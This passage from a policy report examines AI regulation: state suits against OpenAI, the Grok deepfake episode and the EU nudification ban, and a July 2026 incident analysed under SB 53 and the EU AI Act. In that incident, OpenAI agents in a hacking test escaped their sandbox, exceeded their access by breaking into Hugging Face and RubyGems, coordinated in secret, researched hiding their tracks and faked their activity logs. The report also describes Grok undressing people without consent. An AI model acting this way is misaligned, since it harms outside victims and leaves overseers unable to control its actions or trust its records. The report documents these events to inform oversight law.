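State governments are also suing under older laws that do not depend on how a companion chatbot is defined. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. In October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They accuse the company of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety, encouraging emotional dependence, reinforcing delusions and helping users plan violence, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Because the claims rest mainly on consumer protection and public nuisance law, they can cover harm to adults and third parties as well as children.

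The states want financial penalties and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that Arkansas also wants limits on advanced AI testing and self-improving models, two issues that have little to do with the deaths.

OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* points out that the allegations may all concern an older product, since OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers in August. But the campaign group Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended. The eight suits were still pending on 17 November, when the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that California had filed its own suit over a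 break-in by OpenAI's agents.

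## Sexual deepfakes made with Grok and the bans that followed

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that also works inside his social network, X. Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni* reports that Grok gained a button for editing any picture on X just before Christmas 2025. Users could also reply to a stranger's photo with a written request, and Grok would post the altered version publicly. Many people used Grok to make women in photos appear undressed, and some did the same to children. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* mentions fake pictures of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini.

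The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It used AI software to help sort a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. About 65% were sexualised, which implies about 3 million images in 11 days. The sample included 101 images that appeared to show sexualised children, from which the group estimated a total of about 23,000. With only 101 cases, chance alone could put the true figure between about 19,000 and 28,000.

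Later accounts often overstate these findings. Euronews (2026) wrote that Grok had generated "millions of non-consensual sexually explicit images", but the group counted people in swimwear and underwear as sexualised. It also did not see the requests or the original photos, so it could not tell who had consented. The New York Times used a narrower count and estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined another 20,000 images from the week after Christmas. It found that 53% showed people wearing very little, about four in five of whom appeared to be women.

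On 9 January, X limited Grok's replies with pictures to paying subscribers, though other people could still use the separate Grok app. On 14 January, it announced that Grok on X would no longer put real people into bikinis or other revealing clothes for any user. Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photos of themselves and colleagues, often telling it that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month.

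### What European law already required

X already had legal duties in Europe. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) explains that the Digital Services Act requires every online platform to remove illegal content once it knows about it. The largest platforms must also assess the risks of a new feature before they launch it. Yet according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. The European Commission began investigating in January 2026 and had not reached a decision by early December.

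Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or just needed to enforce the Digital Services Act. For Grok on X, enforcement was most of the problem. But the Act applies only when someone shares an image on a platform, so it does not stop a website from undressing a woman in a photo and sending the result privately to a customer. In Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, says he wants to tackle the technology instead of reprimanding platforms.

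A suitable bill was already under way, much as Kingdon's theory would predict. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments mainly to make the AI Act easier to comply with. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the proposal contained no ban on these tools, and that national governments added one in March 2026. The amendments took effect on 27 July, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

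### The wording of the ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. A second clause prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The main duty falls on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. A provider breaks the law if either of these is true:

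- it intends the system to produce such material
- the system foreseeably and repeatably produces such material without significant technical modification, and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards

The second condition is the one that matters for a general-purpose tool like Grok. The preamble suggests safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A filter can therefore be lawful even if someone occasionally gets past it, but the provider has to correct the misuse it sees or hears about. A company may still sell a tool for making intimate images if the tool reliably collects proof of consent from the person depicted.

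A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional reasons. The ban therefore doesn't apply to a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home, and he can be held liable only under other laws.

The European Commission's notice of 2 December, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Under the AI Act, the higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A specialist undressing site with sales of €3 million a year could therefore be fined at most €210,000. The lower limit protects honest start-ups from ruin, but it also limits fines for small companies that exist only to make these images.

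The Commission's AI Office supervises systems built into very large platforms, including Grok on X, and national authorities supervise most others. UA.News, citing Politico, reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed a regulator and that eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had complained about the three countries the week before. The Commission's guidelines on applying the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

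### One act that tightened and delayed

The same amendments postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which require risk management, good-quality data and human oversight. For uses such as sorting job applications or judging whether someone can repay a loan, the start date was delayed by 16 months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, it was delayed by a year, to 2 August 2028. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* reports that the new timetable appeared in the EU's official journal nine days before the first of these rules would have taken effect.

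The EU's reason for the delay was that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. This is a fair point about the standards, because a company can hardly show that its hiring software is accurate enough if nobody has settled how to measure accuracy. It is less convincing about the regulators, because the ban on deepfake tools went ahead in December even though three countries had nobody to enforce it.

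In *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the vote, Michael McNamara, who helped steer the amendments through Parliament, defended the package as extending some deadlines while strengthening protections where possible. Some members may have accepted the delay to get the ban. The Commission had proposed the delay a month before Grok's editing button appeared, so it would probably have passed anyway, but Parliament probably would not have adopted the ban without Grok.

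The two halves of the package affect different people. Women whose pictures Grok had altered could show publicly what had happened, and they got a new protection within a year. People whom a biased program rejects for a job usually never learn of the bias, so no incident draws attention to the harm, and their wait for protection became longer. The package also weakened some other duties. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, objects that companies can now publish less information about systems they judge not to be high-risk.

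The amendments rolled back almost nothing already in force, but they did weaken a requirement on staff knowledge of AI. Since February 2025, companies had been required to make their best efforts to ensure that staff understood AI well enough. They now only have to take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* is therefore slightly wrong to state that nothing already in force was rolled back.

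In this report's terms, the ban is gradual reform because it adds a practice to an existing list of prohibited ones. The delay also leaves the basis of the AI Act in place.

### British and American law

Britain has mainly relied on criminal law. Sharing a fake intimate image of someone without consent has been an offence since January 2024. In June 2025 Parliament also made it an offence to create such an image of an adult, or to ask someone else to create one. Much of the misuse of Grok fell under this new offence, but the law could not be used when the misuse began because ministers did not bring it into force until February 2026, about eight months after it passed.

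The British government then added an offence of making or supplying "nudification" tools to its Crime and Policing Bill. Ministers said in January 2026 that they were targeting apps with that single purpose, so the offence would probably not cover a general-purpose chatbot. Before this, regulators had relied on less direct rules. Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators* reports that in 2025 Ofcom, the British media regulator, fined the company behind the site Undress.cc £50,000 for failing to check that visitors were adults, not for undressing people without their consent.

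The American Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image, including a realistic fake, of an identifiable person without their consent, or to threaten to do so. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

| | Maker of the tool | Platform | Person who makes the image |
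|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban | Bound if the tool is meant for this or lacks adequate safeguards | Bound only if it also provides or deploys the AI system | Bound only when acting professionally |
| British offences and tool ban | Bound if the tool is designed for this | Separate duties under the Online Safety Act | Bound, even if nobody else sees the image |
| US Take It Down Act | Not bound | Must remove images on request | Bound only on publishing or threatening to publish |

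The EU's approach is the only one of the three that clearly requires the maker of a general-purpose image tool to build in safeguards, but it is also the weakest against a private individual who makes an image. A separate EU directive on violence against women, which member states must put into national law by June 2027, will partly make up for this. Its offence applies only if the person makes the image accessible to the public, so it would not cover someone who creates a fake and keeps it private.

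### Whether the ban would have stopped Grok

The EU ban would have applied to Grok whenever it produced nude or sexually explicit pictures. Users needed only a photo and a few words, so the result was foreseeable and easy to repeat. X announced stronger limits within about three weeks of the button appearing, which suggests that reasonable safeguards were available before the launch. A possible fine of up to 7% of worldwide turnover would have given xAI a strong reason to add them. It might still have taken the risk, since X had left Grok out of the risk assessments that the Digital Services Act required. But testing whether a chatbot will undress people in photos takes a regulator far less time than showing that a company's risk report was inadequate.

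The ban would not have applied to many of the images that caused the outcry. Its preamble limits intimate parts to the genitals, pubic area, anus, and exposed buttocks or female breasts, and expressly excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that do not show them. The pictures of Busch in a bikini would probably have been lawful under the ban, although pictures of her in one that left the buttocks bare might not have been. An ordinary bikini picture of a child would probably be lawful under it too, unless the pose amounted to sexually explicit conduct. The main estimates counted swimwear and underwear with nudity, so nobody can say how many of the 3 million images the ban would have prevented.

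One reason to draw the line there is that a ban on every revealing picture would also affect satire, advertising and the similar software shops use to let customers try on swimwear. But an excluded picture can be just as humiliating when a stranger makes it of a real woman and posts it under her own photo. British law goes somewhat further by including parts of the body covered only by underwear, though it is less clear whether a bikini counts. The American act, like the EU ban, requires nudity or sexually explicit conduct.

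The ban therefore passes the repeat test for nude and explicit images but fails it for most bikini images. The US act would have done less, because the person depicted can ask for removal only after the picture is public. On X, thousands of people can see and copy a picture in 48 hours.

### Open models and sites abroad

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer. No company can filter what people do with such a copy or withdraw it later. The preamble to the EU ban therefore says that corrective measures should be reasonable for the way the provider released the system.

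Suppose a developer releases an image model that refuses to make nudes, and a stranger retrains it on pornography and puts it on a website. The developer can argue that retraining is a significant technical modification, so the duty would fall on the stranger. If the stranger only uses the model privately, the ban applies to neither of them. The ban covers AI systems, and under the AI Act a model becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as an interface, so a developer who publishes only the weights may fall outside the ban.

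Websites that host models can close some of this gap. Australia's online safety regulator warned several of them, including Hugging Face, about models people were using to make sexual content involving children. Biometric Update reports that Hugging Face changed its terms in response. This makes the models harder to find but does not affect copies people have already downloaded.

Specialist undressing sites are easier to identify than private users, and the ban applies to any site that offers its service in the EU, wherever its owner is based. But most of the biggest sites were still available in at least two EU countries on the day the ban took effect, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) puts the number at nine of the ten most popular. The tenth, which was governed by Estonian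 law, appeared to have closed.

According to the Austrian Green party (Grüne, 2026), the researchers tested the ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person. None of the sites rejected it, eight started the undressing process without payment, and five produced a free nude. Nine mentioned consent only in their terms of use, usually with a box to tick. These results are strong evidence that the sites lacked working safeguards, but a test on the first day cannot show whether the ban will eventually work.

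The sites received about 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. All ten relied on Cloudflare, which helps websites stay online, eight accepted a Google login, and at least five took payment through services such as Visa, Mastercard or PayPal. A regulator that cannot find a site's owner could try to cut off these services, but the ban places no duty on companies that merely support a site. The Commission has instead used the Digital Services Act to ask Apple, Google and Meta, but not the payment companies, what they are doing to keep such apps off their services.

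Pressure on the owners has sometimes worked. A British-based provider of three popular undressing services blocked Australian users after the Australian regulator warned it in September 2025. Australians had been making about 100,000 visits a month. The services remained available elsewhere, and Australians could still reach them with software that hides their location.

### People already depicted

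The EU ban applies to tools, so it does not remove existing pictures or create a compensation fund for the people in them. Individuals can complain to a regulator or go to court over a prohibited system. They also keep any rights under national law to protect their image, privacy and dignity, though these vary between countries. The ban does not apply to what Grok did eleven months before it took effect.

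Critics worry about how much victims will have to prove. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* reports that Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate, thinks protecting only "identifiable" people sets too high a bar. The requirement should matter little when a picture shows someone's face, but it could exclude a woman whom only her friends recognise, perhaps from a tattoo. The researcher Silvia Semenzin argues that whoever makes or shares a picture should have to prove consent. That would be fairer than asking a woman to prove she never agreed, and the person who made the picture is better able to keep a record of consent.

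Once a sexual deepfake is online, removal is usually the most urgent remedy for the victim. In the EU, she can report it to the platform, which must act if the picture is illegal, but whether a fake is illegal still depends partly on the country. The American rule sets a fixed deadline for removal and requires the platform to look for identical copies. Neither approach helps much if someone has saved the picture and later posts it on a site that ignores removal requests.

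## The Hugging Face breach: what existing laws did and did not require

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and the data used to train and test them. Over a weekend in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents run by OpenAI broke into its internal systems. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and they went to Hugging Face to look for the answers. California already had a law on frontier AI, and the European Union already required developers to report serious incidents, but neither clearly applied.

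### Two months of warnings

OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no access to the open internet. To measure its models' full ability, it had turned off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells, and a research prototype that it never meant to release. The prototype did most of the damage.

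Fortune (2026) traces the start of the trouble to 7 May, when OpenAI was testing an unreleased model. The next day, an agent that needed files from the internet tried to get around the block on internet access. Within a week, agents working on separate tasks were leaving notes for one another on an internal service meant for downloading software. By 26 May, some of them had reached the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team noticed at about that time.

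On 27 June a security alert led staff to the hacking test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the internal service had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July.

A day later, the agents got back on the internet through a different flaw. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally left in public, and on 11 July they entered the company's production systems, which run its live service. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Some accounts date the entry to 9 July, but Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, explains that this is the date of the first action Hugging Face later recovered.

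Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was safe. OpenAI noticed unusual activity inside its own network on 19 July, connected it to the break-in on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

### What the agents reached

Early reports suggested that one or two agents had carried out the attack. OpenAI then let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour. The groups found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the number of attackers.

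By OpenAI's account, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private collections of code. They gained the equivalent of administrator control over one cluster of machines. Dubach puts the number of recorded actions at about 17,600. The agents also reached five customer datasets, which seemed to contain material related to the test.

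Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. It also said that when the company asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, their safety filters blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. The company had to use an openly available model on its own machines instead.

The two companies broadly agree about what happened. In its July statement, OpenAI (2026) called the incident "unprecedented" and described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. It also disclosed that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. By then his company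 had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

### RubyGems

OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, which distributes free software packages for the Ruby programming language. On 11 and 12 May, they uploaded more than 2,000 malicious packages, and the maintainers stopped new sign-ups for four days, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*. The attack was public knowledge at the time, but OpenAI's responsibility for it emerged only months later. The packages made another service's computers fetch documents from British local government websites, though anyone could have downloaded these documents normally.

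The agents also used a flaw that the maintainers did not discover until July to try to steal keys that would have let them publish software under other people's names. RubyGems found no evidence that the attempt had worked, but the researchers could not rule out that it had.

The Nightingale Collective, a non-profit, traced the attack to OpenAI in September, four months after it happened, which RubyGems had not done. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* sets out the evidence. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or author field, and 49 of the files they fetched matched those in another attack by OpenAI's agents, on a German wiki. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems to "carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". This statement describes the document downloads fairly well but omits the attempt to obtain the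 keys.

The researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told the community about the attack. If so, Willison (2026) argues in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own records, even after the Hugging Face breach, or it knew and kept quiet. A law can punish a company that keeps quiet, but a reporting duty is much harder to write for a company that has not noticed the incident, because the deadline usually starts on discovery.

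### Who SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026, six months before the breach. It covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, 100,000 chips would take about 29 days to reach that threshold.

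A company over this threshold is a frontier developer and must report critical safety incidents. If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a *large* frontier developer. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally.

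OpenAI is almost certainly a large frontier developer under SB 53. The law probably also covers the models involved, including the prototype, because its definition of a frontier model doesn't depend on release and OpenAI describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The difficulty is in how the law defines an incident.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The act recognises four kinds of incident:

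- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour

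A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

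The Hugging Face breach closely fits part of that description, because it was a cyberattack carried out without human oversight by models that had evaded their developer's control. But nobody is known to have been hurt, and there is no sign of damage close to $1 billion. The act also doesn't count a fall in the value of a company's shares as damage. The breach was therefore far too small to be the second kind of incident, and the first and third kinds require an injury.

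That leaves deception, but Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, go through its conditions one at a time and doubt that the breach meets all of them. When they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means of solving the task.

Evidence published since then makes it more likely that the agents were deceptive. CNA's *Investigators say hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that METR and Redwood Research found the agents had done "extensive research" on covering their tracks. The two groups also found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. But SB 53 requires deception of the developer, so tricking Hugging Face's security team would not count.

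The act's exception for evaluations probably does not help OpenAI. It covers only evaluations designed to bring out deception against the developer, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exception too broadly, saying that the act expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation the company was running.

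The last condition is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena think that a break-in with limited costs falls far short of mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. But hundreds of agents had shared their discoveries and used them to get into another company's production systems. If that had happened at a hospital network or an electricity company, people could have died. A regulator could reasonably see this as a materially increased risk, but the company decides first and could just as reasonably disagree.

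California's officials agreed with the narrower reading. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. METR and Redwood Research published their findings 16 days later. Even with those findings, a report was probably not mandatory, though the case for requiring one is stronger than it looked in July. RubyGems is an easier case because it involved no known injury and no clear sign that the agents had deceived OpenAI, so it falls outside all four kinds.

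New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have the same gap because they define a critical safety incident in identical terms. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes by their own models days after OpenAI did. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that those escapes did not trigger California's law either.

### A report that would have come too late

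Even if the breach had qualified, the law would not have sped up disclosure and could not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after it voluntarily told the public.

A duty to report near misses might have done more. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. If that had started a 15-day deadline, the state would have had a report by about 10 June, a month before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Writing the report would also have obliged someone senior to ask what was going on. Even in early July, the managers responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' message board. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

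The argument against a wider duty is that it could overwhelm a small office with trivial reports. METR had found earlier in the year that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and most cheating on tests harms nobody. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

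Arnold and Llerena respond that the act requires so little information in each report that it could reasonably require reports more often. A report must give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. They suggest periodic, aggregated reports for less urgent events. Their proposal would cover any unexpected event that reveals dangerous abilities or a security failure. This is a better test than proven deception, because finding out whether a model was deceiving anyone often takes an investigation.

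Other provisions of SB 53 could apply to a breach like this one. A large developer must describe in its safety framework how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight, and it can be fined up to $1 million for breaking that framework. How much this requires depends on what the company promised there. The summaries of internal risk are a weaker requirement still, because they cover "any assessment" the company has made and the act sets no minimum standard for one, so a company that assesses its risks less carefully has less to report.

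The act also gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand documents, question staff or inspect a system. Mission Local reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the breach, and the Associated Press reported in November that the state had sued OpenAI over it. Other outsiders have needed OpenAI's permission to investigate. METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first warnings, in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

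Newsom's office defends SB 53 as "designed to be updated", and the act requires an annual review of how it defines "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first review is due by 1 January 2027. The breach exposed a gap in the definition of a critical safety incident, which the required review does not cover. Changing that definition takes a new law, which OpenAI now supports.

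### The European duty to report

The EU AI Act puts special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the breach, the Commission could not fine providers that failed to report.

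The drafters took the term "serious incident" from the part of the act that deals with AI systems, such as software for hiring staff or diagnosing disease. It means an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
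- serious harm to property or the environment

The reporting duty, however, falls on the provider of a *model*. The act treats a model as only one part of a system, so a strict reader could ask whether a fault in a model alone counts. This is less of a problem for the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had connected its models to tools, memory and a working computer environment, and the combination looks very much like a system.

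The kinds of harm that count are a bigger obstacle. Nobody is known to have died or fallen ill, and any disruption was reversible because Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines. Harm to property is the most obvious category, but the agents mostly copied things. A company whose source code is copied still has the code, and it can quickly replace stolen credentials. Hugging Face certainly lost time and money, though a court might treat that as economic loss instead of serious harm to property. The fundamental-rights category could apply if the datasets contained personal information, because EU law protects personal data as a right.

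The Commission takes a broader view and treats serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model as serious incidents. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, does the same and includes cyberattacks among its examples. It gives a company five days to make a first report after learning that its model was involved. On that reading, OpenAI had until 25 July. But the code is voluntary, and the Commission's interpretation does not bind the courts. A company could argue that the legislature listed four kinds of harm and that a cybersecurity breach was not one of them.

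The reporting duty may also not have applied to the prototype, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and OpenAI never intended to sell this one. A company could therefore keep its most capable model for internal use and argue that the duty never starts. The exclusion makes much more sense for a university experiment that stays in the laboratory than for one that has broken into another company.

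OpenAI could not rely on this argument for the whole incident, because GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. One agent running on that model executed code on a Hugging Face production server, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI might reply that the version it tested had reduced safeguards and so differed from the product it sells, but that reply seems weak because the underlying model was the same.

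The commentator harmoniousdiscourse argues in *The Courtesy Regime* that no state, federal or European rule required either company to say anything. This is probably right about California but too confident about Europe, where the Commission's reading would have required a report to the AI Office, though not a public announcement or a warning to Hugging Face. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities.

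Data breach laws do not fill the gap either. California requires a hacked company to notify people whose personal information was stolen, but no similar rule applies to a company whose software did the hacking.

### Computer crime without a criminal

If a person had done what OpenAI's agents did, the case would be straightforward to prosecute. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that the same acts by a foreign state would probably be criminal and would lead to an indictment or sanctions.

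The word "intentionally" makes this law hard to apply to the breach. An AI agent is not a legal person, so prosecutors cannot charge it. A company can commit a crime, but normally only through what its employees do and intend. OpenAI's employees intended the agents to attack test machines inside a sandbox, and had tried to keep the agents there. In 1986, Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in this part of the law to avoid punishing people who access someone else's files by mistake.

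The best-known case about runaway software only partly helps a prosecutor. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet and crashed thousands of computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant to get into the computers, even though he had not meant to damage them. A developer therefore cannot escape liability just because its software did more harm than it expected. But unlike Morris, OpenAI did not intend its software to enter other people's computers.

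A better argument against OpenAI is based on what it knew. By 5 July its staff had learned that agents in this test had broken into an internal service, and they restarted the tests two days later with the safety filters still off. American courts sometimes treat people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI had every reason to expect another escape.

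This looks more like carelessness than intention. Before restarting, OpenAI had blocked the weaknesses it knew about, but the agents got out through one it did not know about. Different employees also knew different things. Courts have sometimes combined what a company's employees knew, but they are less willing to infer intention from that combined knowledge. The argument for intention would be much stronger against a company that had seen its agents attack an outsider and then ran the same test with the same protections.

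Hugging Face could in principle sue under the same act, which allows civil claims for losses of at least $5,000 in a year. It would still have to prove a violation, including intent, and the act rules out claims for negligent software design. An ordinary negligence claim would fit the facts better, because it would depend on whether OpenAI took reasonable care. But a victim can bring one only after the damage is done, and only if it knows whom to sue, which the people who run RubyGems did not know for four months.

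### The gaps side by side

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | The July breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm level | Injury, or a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage; deception needs no harm but must show increased catastrophic risk | Four kinds of serious harm; the Commission adds serious cybersecurity breaches | A break-in with no known injuries |
| Type of model | Frontier models, released or not | Doubtful for models never put on the market | Mainly an unreleased prototype |
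| Content of reports | Date, reasons, a short statement and whether use was internal | The voluntary code asks for the chain of events, the harm, the response and the causes | OpenAI chose what to publish |
| Power to investigate | None for the office that receives reports | The AI Office can demand information and test models, with fines from August 2026 | METR and Redwood Research worked within limits agreed with OpenAI |
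| Sharing | The state may pass reports to other authorities; no duty to tell victims | Confidential, but the EU can share information with governments that have agreed to protect it | Hugging Face learned who was responsible a week after stopping the attack |

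## California's rewrite after the breach

SB 1047, the bill on outside audits that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down. Newsom objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems and said smaller models could be just as dangerous, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *California, New York Could Become First States to Enact Laws*. He asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 followed in 2025. Legislators dropped that bill's requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to satisfy opponents, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted at the time. After the Hugging Face breach, Newsom's administration recommended outside checks and a power to shut models down.

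### Two laws on outside checks

Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), seven weeks after OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible for the breach. He signed AB 1405 the same month. Legislators had been rewriting SB 813 since 2025, so the breach did not prompt the bill.

SB 813 covers "independent verification organisations", which the state designates as experts in assessing AI risks. By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must consult working groups on standards and set up a way to select and regulate these organisations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, who check whether systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence. Neither law requires developers to hire a verification organisation or an auditor.

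An early draft of SB 813 gave developers a reason to seek voluntary certification. If someone sued over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Legislators dropped this presumption. The change helped third parties, who already find it hard to prove carelessness inside a company they have never dealt with, but it left developers with little to gain from certification.

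### The governor's four questions

Newsom told Politico that he had been working on a response since "that Hugging Face incident", according to California Political Review's *Newsom floats prospect of special session or executive action on AI* (2026). The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, cites AI agents that hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. It tells the agency to publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months before SB 813 requires. It also gave the agency until 16 November to advise whether four changes to the law were feasible and likely to work:

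- placing verification organisations inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers
- having outsiders verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss-of-control incidents like the recent ones

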